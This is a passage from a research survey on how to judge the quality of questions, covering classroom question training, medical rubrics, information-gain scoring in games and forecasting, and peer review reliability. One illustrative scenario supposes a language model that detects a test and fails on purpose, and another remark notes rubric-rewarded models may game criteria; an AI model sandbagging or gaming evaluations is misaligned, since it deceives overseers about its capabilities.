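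A stem supplies only the form of a question. The student still has to choose two things worth comparing, and the stem doesn't help with that choice. A glossary of 50 terms contains 1,225 different pairs, so a short program could write 1,225 questions from the first stem alone, nearly all of them pointless. A student who understands the subject would discard most of those pairs without writing them down.

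In one of the eight stems, students ask what they still don't understand. Unlike the other stems, it can't be completed by a program from a glossary, because the answer depends on students noticing their own confusion. This makes it closer to Scardamalia and Bereiter's knowledge-based questions. Researchers use a version of it when they list results their current explanation doesn't fit.

### Doctors and other health professionals

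Medical schools teach students to turn an uncertainty about a patient into a question whose answer they can look up. The usual template is PICO, which stands for patient, intervention, comparison and outcome. A student might ask whether one drug prevents more strokes than another in older people with high blood pressure.

Cochrane's *Interventions to improve question formulation in professional practice and self-directed learning*, a 2010 review by Horsley and colleagues, looked for controlled studies of training health professionals to ask better questions. The reviewers found only four, which were too varied to combine statistically, and generally rated them at high risk of bias. In three, the training improved participants' questions in the short or medium term. Only one followed participants for a year, and by then their skills had declined. The reviewers found no studies of whether training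 makes professionals ask more questions. *What Are the Effects of Teaching Evidence-Based Health Care (EBHC)?*, an overview of reviews, reports that none of them found a study that measured effects on medical practice.

A later trial shows how easily scores can rise. Eldredge, Schiff and Langsjoen (2023), in *Effectiveness of a question formulation rubric with second-year medical students*, tested a rubric they consider more versatile than PICO, which they argue suits only questions about treatment. They gave 72 students a short account of a 73-year-old man with Parkinson disease and asked for one question that would lead to the best treatment. They then explained the rubric to everyone for five minutes, and about half of the students also had a 25-minute training session. Two days after the first test, all the students wrote another question about the same patient, this time with the rubric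 available.

Out of 50 points, the average score rose from 13.1 to 37.7 among students with the extra training, and from 16.8 to 37.4 among those without it. The confidence intervals are consistent with the extra training having raised or lowered scores by roughly five points, but most of the improvement clearly didn't depend on it. The improvement may not have required much learning either, because the students had seen the marking scheme, were allowed to use it, and had the same patient both times. Everyone heard the explanation, so the trial also can't show how much scores would have risen on a second attempt without it.

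The rubric gives 15 points for identifying the main problem, 10 if the question makes sense by itself, and up to 15 for details such as the patient's age and how long the illness has lasted. A student can earn most of these points by asking which of two drugs would do more for a 73-year-old man with advanced Parkinson disease, a question already in the account. Another student might ask whether a medicine the man already takes is causing his symptoms, as some medicines do. That question would probably score lower because it leaves out the details, although a yes would change the treatment completely.

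The rubric is still reasonable for its purpose of preparing students to search the medical literature, because a precise question saves a busy doctor time even if it's obvious. But students' scores more than doubled after five minutes with the marking scheme, so a model rewarded by rubric, as in IntelliAsk, will probably learn to meet the criteria quickly too.

### Language models as tutors

Teachers need a lot of time to write prompts for every lesson, and language models can now write them instead. In *GPT-3-driven pedagogical agents to train children's curious question-asking skills* (2023), Rania Abdelghani and colleagues tested this with 75 primary-school children aged 9 and 10. They used GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model far weaker than current ones, to try to get the children to ask about things a text didn't cover.

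The researchers compared three kinds of training. One group of children received closed cues written by people, each leading to one particular question. A second group received closed cues written by GPT-3, and a third received open cues from GPT-3 that could lead to several questions. For a text about octopuses, a closed cue might give the word "how" and a hint about changing colour, while an open cue might only mention camouflage. Children with open cues did better than those with closed cues, who did about equally well whether people or GPT-3 had written them, so the model could replace the human writers.

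Open cues may have helped because they left the children more of the work of finding a question. Each group had only about 25 children, so the result needs to be replicated. All three groups had training, so comparing them shows which cues work better, but not how much any of them improves on ordinary lessons. The study also counted a question as a success if it was curious, meaning that it went beyond the text. Asking what octopuses dream about and asking how an apparently colour-blind animal matches the colours around it both meet that standard, though biologists have spent years on the second question.

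Access to a language model doesn't seem to teach students to ask good questions by itself. In a 2025 study, Abdelghani and colleagues watched 63 students aged 14 and 15 use ChatGPT to solve science problems. Many struggled to ask clear questions that fitted the task and to judge the answers. Their explanations of the science often remained vague or wrong, even on subjects they said they knew well.

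In 2024, Yiren Liu and colleagues built CoQuest, a system that uses a language model to propose research questions, and tried it with 20 researchers in human-computer interaction. One version offered several questions at once, and the other built each new question on the one before. During the task, the researchers found the second version's questions more creative, but afterwards they considered the first version more creative. Ratings that depend on when people are asked for them are a weak guide to which questions are better. The experiment also didn't test whether the researchers later asked better questions without the system.

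### What the tests could detect

The reading studies were meant to improve pupils' comprehension, not to produce better researchers. The psychologists Beth Davey and Susan McBride taught pupils to write "think-type" questions and, according to University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Question-Generation Instructional Procedure*, told them that such questions help them remember key information and notice what they haven't understood. Comprehension tests can detect that benefit but not whether the questions themselves improved, because pupils who wrote poor questions but read the passage more carefully would score just as well. Rosenshine similarly attributes the gains to searching the text and combining information from different parts of it.

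On the last day of Davey and McBride's training, pupils had to write three acceptable questions for each of three passages, and those who couldn't received more teaching. Most of the other studies didn't report how well pupils had learned to ask questions. The standards teachers set could rule out research questions altogether. One programme taught pupils that a good question "can be answered by the story", whereas Abdelghani's team wanted the opposite, questions that the text couldn't answer.

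The medical rubric and the counts of curious questions measure the questions themselves, but mainly their form. To detect a gain in insight, researchers would have to wait some weeks after the training, then ask trained and untrained students for questions about an unfamiliar subject, without prompts. Experts would compare the questions in pairs, one from each group, without knowing who wrote which. Scardamalia and Bereiter came close when they had children's questions rated for educational value, but they compared the circumstances in which children asked, not the effects of training. If experts preferred the trained student's question 60% of the time, about 194 independent pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such a study would be large for this field but not impractical.

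## Scoring a question by the information its answer would bring

Schemes for grading classroom questions mostly ignore what the asker already knows. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018) point out in *Do People Ask Good Questions?* that even a deep question is uninformative if the learner already knows the answer. They score a question by how much its answer should reduce the asker's uncertainty. This is the most mathematical of the four ways to score a question, and it doesn't depend on an expert's opinion.

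### Entropy and expected information gain

Suppose a language model has started to fail a test that it used to pass. Its developers have four explanations, which they consider equally likely. Further training may have damaged the skill (A) or made the model misread the instructions (B), or the testing software may be marking correct answers wrong (C) or cutting answers short (D). Entropy measures how uncertain the developers are. For explanations with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

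H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and its unit is the bit. With N equally likely explanations, the formula simplifies to log₂ N, the version that *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) uses to score language models' questions in guessing games. Four equally likely explanations have an entropy of 2 bits, two have an entropy of 1 bit, and a single certain explanation has an entropy of 0.

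A question's expected information gain is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. Asking whether the fault lies in the model separates A and B from C and D. Either answer leaves two explanations, so the gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Asking whether the explanation is A leaves one explanation a quarter of the time, with an entropy of 0, and three the rest of the time, with an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the gain is only 0.81 bits.

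A yes-or-no question can gain at most 1 bit, and the possible gain shrinks as people become surer. If the developers gave A a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, their entropy would be 0.24 bits, which is the most any question about the cause could gain. The calculation uses the askers' own probabilities, so a group that is confidently wrong will give low scores to the questions that would correct it.

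An answer can also leave people less certain than they were. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who is 90% sure that a candidate will win an election until a scandal lowers this to 50%. Entropy rises by 0.53 bits, although the news is clearly informative. *CruxBench* therefore scores each answer by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the answer moves the probabilities. In this example, it is 0.74 bits. Averaged over all possible answers, the reduction in entropy and the divergence are equal.

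### Information and usefulness

Tao's question about a remote digit of pi has ten equally likely answers, so answering it would gain log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, more than three times the maximum for a yes-or-no question. Unlike information gain, the expected value of information depends on what people could do with the answer. It is how much better an outcome they can expect if they act after hearing the answer than if they act now.

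Suppose the developers have time either to retrain the model, which works if the explanation is A or B, or to repair the software, which works if it is C or D. Either choice now has a 50% chance of success. Asking whether the fault is in the model gains 1 bit and raises that chance to 100%. Asking whether the explanation is A or C also gains 1 bit, but the chance stays at 50%, so by itself the answer doesn't help them choose.

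Research questions seldom inform a single decision with known payoffs, so their value in this sense is hard to calculate. For this reason, Rothe and colleagues associate pure information gain with basic research and curiosity. Forecasting researchers also use "value of information" more loosely, to mean how much they expect an answer to shift beliefs, whether or not a decision depends on it.

### Inventing and recognising good questions in Battleship

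Rothe and colleagues wanted a setting in which people could ask whatever they liked but a computer could still calculate the value of every question. They used a version of the game Battleship, in which three ships, each two to four tiles long, lie hidden on a 6 × 6 grid in one of about 1.6 million possible arrangements. Forty people recruited online each saw 18 partly uncovered boards and typed one question about each. They couldn't combine two questions, and each question had to be answerable with a single word, number or coordinate.

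The researchers discarded invalid, ambiguous and hard-to-model questions, then rewrote each of the remaining 605 by hand as a short program. For example, "How many tiles is the blue ship?" became a function that takes a board and returns the length of its blue ship. A computer can run this function on every arrangement that fits the uncovered tiles, count how often each answer comes up, and calculate the expected information gain. The researchers also calculated each question's expected savings, the number of mistakes the answer should prevent when a player guesses the remaining tiles. Asking how many tiles the ships cover in total gains a lot of information but saves few mistakes, because the answer doesn't show where the ships are.

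People asked sensible questions but rarely the best ones. Questions about a single tile, the only kind the ordinary game allows, gained 0.75 bits of information on average, while the more inventive questions gained 1.26. The questions lost value when the researchers moved them to other boards, so people had adapted them to the board they saw. But on all 18 boards, most questions were well below the best that anyone asked. The correlation between how often people asked a question and how much information it would bring was only 0.16.

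In a second experiment, 45 other people ranked six of these questions for each board. Their average rankings correlated at 0.89 with expected information gain. How often people had thought of the same six questions was almost uncorrelated with information gain (−0.04). In a third experiment, people were paid for guessing tiles correctly after they heard the answer, and the correlation for rankings was 0.87. Expected savings predicted most individuals' choices better than information gain did, so people seem to have considered what they would do with the answer.

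The 0.89 somewhat exaggerates how well one person can judge, because it averages out the errors of 45 people and because the researchers chose the six questions to differ widely in information and popularity. Still, recognising a good question was evidently much easier than inventing one. It is less clear whether this holds for research. Battleship players all know the rules that determine which boards are possible, whereas the two experts who compared research questions for Sinhahajari and colleagues agreed only slightly more often than chance.

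### Language models as question askers

If good questions are easier to recognise than to invent, a system can generate many and keep the best. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024) did this for Battleship by sampling several candidate questions and asking the one with the highest expected information gain. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) extended the method to full two-player games. A "captain" sees a partly uncovered 8 × 8 board and can ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions and fire up to 40 shots. A "spotter" sees the whole board and answers the questions.

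The researchers recorded 126 games between 42 people, then had three language models play as captain. They assumed that 10% of answers would be wrong, which lowers the maximum information gain from a question from 1 bit to 0.531 bits. The targeting score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a captain misses ships or wastes shots. In the last two columns, the model proposed up to ten questions each time and a program chose the most informative one.

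| Captain | Bits per question | Questions that gained nothing | Targeting score | Bits, best of ten | Targeting score, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.351 | 2.8% | 0.615 | – | – |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 | 18.5% | 0.367 | 0.469 | 0.393 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 14.6% | 0.450 | 0.476 | 0.471 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 0.716 | 0.499 | 0.698 |

GPT-5, released in 2025, already asked more informative questions than people did. Choosing the best of ten questions nearly doubled the information that Llama-4-Scout gained per question, but barely improved its play, because the model couldn't use the answers to choose good shots. When a program also chose the shots, its targeting score rose to 0.741. A program that asked no questions and always fired at the tile most likely to be a hit scored 0.614, almost the same as people who asked roughly eight questions per game.

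Better questions helped more in Guess Who?, where the player has eight yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 characters. Choosing the most informative question raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 30% to 45% and GPT-4o's from 62% to 73%. Each figure comes from only 60 games, and neither increase is statistically significant on its own. In *GuessingGame* (2025), where questions can be open-ended, an increase of one standard deviation in information gain was associated with a 43% shorter expected game.

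Other tests change the score. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) measures the share of the remaining entropy that each question is expected to remove, because later questions have less uncertainty left to remove. A question expected to remove 1 bit scores 50% when 2 bits remain and 100% when only 1 remains. In *Game of Thought* (2026), an opponent picks the hidden item to make the search as hard as possible, which penalises strategies that work well on average but badly for a few items.

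A language model can be trained to ask informative questions, but the skill may be narrow. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) reports training a model to imitate a program that always asks the question with the highest expected information gain. The skill didn't transfer to a kind of puzzle left out of the training. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Qiu and colleagues, in which models trained to copy such a program's predictions, rather than its questions, did improve in new domains. If the skill doesn't transfer from one puzzle to another, there is little reason to expect practice on puzzles to produce better research questions.

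### Hypotheses that nobody has listed

All these calculations start from a complete list of possibilities. Grand and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a model that can generate possible game boards. They could write this model by hand for Battleship, and they suggest that computers might learn such models for less tidy problems. But an insightful research question may be valuable because it adds a possibility missing from the list.

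Suppose a colleague of the developers asks whether their model would still fail if it couldn't tell it was being tested. Explanations A to D all predict that it would, so the question's expected information gain is zero. But the colleague has thought of a fifth explanation, that the model recognises the test and fails on purpose. If this is true, the question is the best anyone has asked, yet it gets the same score as an irrelevant one.

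No answer can correct the omission within the calculation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, multiplies each explanation's old probability by how well it predicted the answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1, so an explanation that starts at zero stays there. The developers could reserve 10% for "something else", but that entry makes no predictions, so they still couldn't calculate the gain from a question about it. If they instead add the fifth explanation and consider all five equally likely, their entropy rises from 2 bits to 2.32. The question has then helped them, even though it has made them more uncertain and no one has answered it yet.

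Even when the list of possible answers is complete, their probabilities may be unknown. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6, so learning whether a roll came up a star could bring anywhere from 0.65 bits to 1 bit of information. For a research question, the range could be much wider.

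### Narrow questions and forecasters' estimates

One reply is to use the score only for narrow empirical questions. For example, an experiment testing whether a model sides with its grader or its user has few possible outcomes, and researchers can predict them. The score can help a team choose between such experiments, but only after someone has thought of the broader question. It also depends on how the team combines its predictions. If half the researchers are 95% sure of one outcome and half are 95% sure of the other, each expects to gain 0.29 bits, but their average prediction is 50%, which implies an expected gain of 1 bit. The second figure is probably the better guide, since either outcome will surprise half the team.

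Another reply is to ask forecasters how an answer would change their estimate of something important. They don't have to list every way the outcome could happen, and their estimates can allow for possibilities they can't spell out. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of some disaster at 10% and thinks there is a 20% chance that a warning sign will appear. If it appears, the estimate will rise to 30%, and otherwise it will fall to 5%. The forecaster's uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.469 bits now and would average 0.405 bits after learning whether the sign appeared, so the answer should remove about 14% of it.

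McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, scored questions by how much their answers would inform a forecast of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with exceptional records of accurate prediction) about events that would change their minds, and turned the results into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would change their forecasts. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The best interview question would remove 6.3% of the possible uncertainty, and the best popular one 0.3%.

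The popular questions were easy to beat, because platforms don't choose questions for what they would reveal about extinction. The scores also rest on eight people's guesses, some made very quickly, about how they would react. But the method shows that a researcher can score open-ended questions without a complete list of hypotheses.

The same approach can measure how far a question would reduce a disagreement. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds, but one of the best was expected to close only about 5% of the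 gap. One highly informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their views, which is useful evidence for a forecaster but doesn't suggest a line of research into AI.

Dai and colleagues measured real reactions instead of stated ones. They gave eight language models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, where prices reflect traders' estimates of an event's probability. For each question, a model proposed a smaller question that would be settled sooner, and they measured how far the market price moved around the time the smaller question was settled. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of 0.016 bits. Picking moments at random gave 0.007 bits, and picking the largest movement with hindsight gave 0.129. Scores correlated at 0.90 with the models' general capability, so newer models would probably do better, although eight models is a small sample.

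Small differences in wording can change such scores greatly. For a market on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of 2025, several models asked whether police would arrest a suspect. When police did, the price rose from about 24% to 43%, and the question scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, and that question scored 0.002 bits. Unrelated news can also move prices, so Dai and colleagues trust only a model's average score. Most research questions also have no market that could be used to score them.

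Someone still has to choose the target of a forecast or market in advance, such as extinction by 2100 or the return of the jewels. A question that shows the target is badly framed earns no credit. Researchers could partly allow for this by collecting estimates before and after people read a question, since a question that raises a new possibility should change some estimates before anyone answers it. Persuasive wording could also change estimates, so researchers would need to check whether the possibility later proved worth considering.

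## Peer review as a measure of research quality

Journals, conferences and funding agencies ask experts to read and score research. They can't wait years to see what comes of a project, and they rarely calculate how much information it would bring. Peer review has produced the largest record of experts judging research, and developers who want to test or train an AI research assistant on expert judgement will probably draw on it. Reviewers mostly judge finished papers or detailed proposals, so their scores reflect the quality of the method, writing and results as well as the question.

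### Two committees for the same papers

In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Each committee normally had at least three reviewers and an area chair, a senior researcher who recommends a decision. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment and look back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran the 2021 experiment and report it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). In 2021, the reviewers didn't know that a second committee had the same paper.

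| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

In 2021, one committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, but only 99 papers were on both lists. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of all papers. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.35. The 23.0% figure slightly understates the disagreement because it counts as agreements 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

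A correlation of 0.59 is consistent with about half of the accepted papers changing. If scores follow a normal distribution and each committee accepts its top 23%, the two lists will share about 51% of their papers. If the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.59, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.32 for one reviewer, close to the 0.31 for a single art critic in the Chicago still-life experiment.

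The two 2021 committees agreed least about the best papers. They picked 29 and 25 papers to highlight as talks, and only three papers were on both lists. Given the 0.59 correlation between their scores, we would expect about seven, so choosing highlights was probably noisier than scoring, although the numbers are small. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the people choosing the talks also considered how many attendees a paper would interest.

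Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. Some area chairs accepted a paper but would have been content to reject it, or the reverse. If these decisions count as agreements when the other committee decided the opposite way, disagreement falls to 16.0%. When the organisers later showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, 48% of the responses were that the paper could have gone either way, 45% favoured the area chair's original decision, and 7% favoured the other committee's. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite conclusions.

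Little of this disagreement comes from some reviewers being harsher than others. Cortes and Lawrence divided the variance in the 2014 scores into 1.28 for differences between papers, 0.24 for differences in reviewers' general harshness, and 1.27 for individual reviewers' opinions of particular papers. Correcting for harshness therefore removes only about 9% of the variance.

These figures would give a reliability of 0.50 for one reviewer and 0.75 for three, well above the two committees' 0.55. Reviewers of the same paper may have influenced each other. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, found that discussion greatly increased agreement within panels but not between them.

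### Reviewers of the same grant applications

Grant reviewers judge work before it is done, which is closer to judging a research question. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 experienced reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement on which applications were better, in either the scores or the written comments. Reviewers also had no common way of turning strengths and weaknesses into scores. Pier says in Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

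NIH had funded all 25 applications, some after revision, so they were probably much more alike than an ordinary batch. That similarity lowers reliability, as Erosheva, Martinková and Lee showed in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability* with 72 applications to another biomedical programme. The reliability of a single reviewer's score was about 0.4 across all 72, but estimates for the top fifth alone could fall to zero. Pier's result therefore doesn't show that reviewers can't tell a good application from a bad one.

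Low agreement between reviewers is common, but studies of whole batches of applications find more agreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the disagreement, which fits the NeurIPS result on harshness. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria to help only a little. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement on applications to a European fellowship programme, even before the reviewers met.

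A funder that can support only one application in ten still has to choose among the best, where reviewers agree least. Pier's team suggested rejecting the weaker applications and drawing lots among the rest. Erosheva and colleagues point out that reviewers in these studies rated applications on a scale meant for the whole range of applications. A second round comparing only the finalists might work better, and the existing data can't rule that out.

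### Whether scores predict influence

To test validity, Cortes and Lawrence counted the citations that the 2014 submissions had received after about seven years. They used the logarithm of the count so that a few heavily cited papers wouldn't dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

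Part of that contrast would arise even if reviewers were equally good at both, because selection narrows the range of scores. If the correlation among all submissions is *r*, and the scores of a selected group have a standard deviation *u* times as large as the scores of all submissions, the correlation within the group is

*r*′ = *ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

under the usual assumptions. Suppose the correlation among all submissions is 0.30 and the conference accepts the top quarter by score. The accepted papers' scores then vary only about half as much (*u* = 0.49), while luck, fashion and the authors' reputations still affect their citations as much as before. The correlation falls to 0.15 among accepted papers. It falls less among rejected papers, to 0.22, because their scores are more spread out.

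An overall correlation of 0.30 would therefore produce the 0.22 that Cortes and Lawrence found. Their correlation of 0.05 for accepted papers is only about two standard errors below the expected 0.15. Reviewers may be worse at judging strong papers than weak ones, but the difference is smaller than it appears from the two correlations.

Reviewers in 2014 also answered a separate question about whether a paper could have a major impact. Their answers correlated with the citations of accepted papers at 0.16, three times as strongly as the main score. The two committees' answers correlated with each other at only 0.27, and correcting for that noise raises the correlation with citations to about 0.16/√0.27, or 0.31. Asking reviewers directly about impact seems to predict citations better than relying on a general score.

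The best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence reflects how clearly a paper is written. Reviewers may also be more confident about popular topics, which attract more citations anyway.

Evidence from NIH grants looks more favourable. Two economists compared the review scores of 137,215 grants awarded from 1980 to 2008 with the research that followed. Among applicants with similar records in the same field and year, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. The difference was larger for exceptional work, with 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. Without adjusting for applicants' records, the difference in citations was about 20%, so most of that difference did not come from reviewers favouring well-known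 applicants.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same grants and found that scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. The two results are compatible. The average grant led to 291 citations, so 15% is about 43 citations, but the standard deviation was 574. A difference of 43 citations per grant matters across thousands of grants, but it barely helps predict which of two grants will do better.

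Many of the older grants had scores that would be too poor to win funding now. According to Pacific Standard's *Why the National Institutes of Health Should Replace Peer Review*, the relationship almost disappeared when the team kept only grants in the top 20 percentiles, although those in the top 2 percentiles did produce more papers and citations. Narrowing the range of scores would weaken the correlation in any case, but reviewers now have to choose within that narrower range.

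Selection can even reverse a relationship. About 1% of the grants had scores worse than the 50th percentile, and within this group, grants with worse scores tended to get more citations. Officials had made an exception to fund these applications, presumably because they saw strengths that the reviewers had missed. An application with a terrible score needed especially impressive strengths to win funding, so the worst-scored grants in the sample could easily be among the better ones.

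None of these studies can show what rejected applicants would have achieved with the money. Citations are also a worse measure of quality for unusual work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found in *Bias against Novelty in Science* that novel papers vary more in citation counts, often take longer to be recognized, and are less likely to be among the most cited when only the first few years are counted. A reviewer who correctly rates such a paper highly could therefore appear to be wrong for a long time.

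### Reviewers and new ideas

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan et al., 2016) reports an experiment run inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. The first round asked for ideas and hypotheses about endocrine disease in proposals of about six pages, so judging them was unusually close to judging research questions. Each of the 142 reviewers received 15 of the 150 proposals, assigned at random, and scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

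In one study, experts gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. Scores were about one point lower for the closest pairings of reviewer and proposal than for the most distant. Reviewers were assigned at random, which makes this convincing evidence that closeness caused the lower scores. The researchers think experts notice more problems in work close to their own, because it takes more knowledge to see flaws than merits. If so, anyone comparing questions from different fields should check that the reviewers are about equally close to each question.

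The study measured a proposal's novelty as the share of possible pairs of its standard medical keywords that had never appeared together in earlier research. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjustment for topic, the author's record and features of the text. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty.

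This evidence is weaker than the evidence on expertise, because nobody can assign novelty at random. The estimate uses 689 reviews of at most 72 proposals and adjusts for a long list of individual keywords. Without adjustments, the estimated penalty is 0.25 points, and the true penalty could be zero. Boudreau and colleagues argue that their adjustments isolate the effect of novelty, but they accept that very novel proposals may really be less likely to succeed.

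Journals, by contrast, were more likely to accept more novel manuscripts, even when reviewers had been equally enthusiastic about less novel ones, according to University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022). The study, by Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues, covered 20,538 manuscripts submitted to two biology journals, *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. An earlier version, *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, rated manuscripts as more novel if their reference lists contained a more unusual combination of journals. At the leading biology journal, the most novel fifth were 18.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. The mid-ranking journal showed no preference.

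Editors may account for much of the difference. Teplitskiy and Peng (2020) report in *Does peer review stifle innovation?* that reviewers for the two biology journals were neutral about novelty, while editors at the leading one favoured it at each stage. A funder that only averages reviewers' scores has no editor to do this. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that averaging disadvantages novel ideas because they seldom get high scores from everyone. However, Wadley reports in *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* that reviewers in the journal study disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about others. A manuscript's results probably settle some of the doubts that divide reviewers of a proposal.

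Both patterns could also be correct judgements. Suppose 20% of novel projects succeed and 60% of conventional ones do, but a novel success is worth twice as much. The average novel project is then worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, compared with 0.6 for a conventional one, so a reviewer of proposals should prefer the conventional project. A journal editor sees mostly the projects that succeeded, and should prefer the novel ones. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) presents a mathematical model of this conflict, in which reviews of plans and reviews of results reward different research questions.

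The studies also measured different things. An unusual pair of medical keywords may signal a strange hypothesis, while an unusual reference list may only mean that the authors read widely. Wadley describes the journals as favouring novel work that is well situated in the existing literature, which seems closer to the moderate novelty that Boudreau's reviewers rewarded than to the extreme novelty they penalised. Nobody has followed the same ideas from proposal to publication with one measure of novelty. Until someone does, the proposal experiment is probably the better guide to how experts will treat unfamiliar research questions, because its reviewers also had to judge ideas before there were any results.

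### Reviews written by AI

Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI text, estimated that language models wrote about 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), according to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026). The same paper cites a 2025 study by Russo Latona and colleagues, who found that AI-assisted reviews raise papers' scores and chances of acceptance. Recent review data therefore mix human judgement with model output, and a model trained on reviewers' questions, such as IntelliAsk, may partly be learning from other models.

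*ReviewerToo* (2025) tested AI reviewers on 1,963 ICLR submissions. The AI reviewers matched the conference's accept-or-reject decisions 81.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The comparison slightly favours the humans, whose reviews had contributed to those decisions. The AI reviewers did well at checking facts and covering the literature, but did poorly at assessing new methods and theoretical contributions. A language-model judge rated their reviews above the human average and below the best experts, but such a judge may give higher scores to prose like its own.

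In the largest trial, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence gave authors AI reviews alongside human ones. A multi-stage system that could run code and search the web wrote all the AI reviews in less than 24 hours. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and organisers. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy and suggestions for research. The survey was optional and measured how useful people found the reviews, not whether the reviews identified better papers.

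AI can also advise human reviewers. In a trial at ICLR 2025 covering more than 20,000 reviews, 27% of the reviewers who received AI feedback revised their reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), which describes the trial, argues that conferences are adopting such tools before anyone has tested them properly. It also cites a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers opposed official AI reviews.

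ReviewerToo and the AAAI trial used models from 2025, and current ones may judge novelty better. Higher agreement with human decisions would still be hard to interpret. If a second committee would change half of a conference's acceptances, an AI reviewer that matched all of the first committee's decisions would have learned the effects of chance as well as the committee's judgement. Running the same model ten times wouldn't help much, because the runs would share most of their errors.

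### What reviewers can certify

Researchers often say that reviewers recognise bad work more reliably than good work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Some of that gap arises because reviewers reject more often than they accept, which makes them more likely to agree on rejections by chance. When two committees judged the same papers at NeurIPS in 2021, each rejected 85% of the papers the other rejected and accepted 49% of the papers the other accepted. Random decisions at the same rates would have given 77% and 23%. Both observed rates are about 35% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, so the decisions alone don't show that committees recognise bad papers more reliably than good ones.

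Specific faults are better evidence, because other people can check them once someone has pointed them out. The 2021 organisers accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers for this reason. The committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal in two more papers, which the organisers accepted with conditions.

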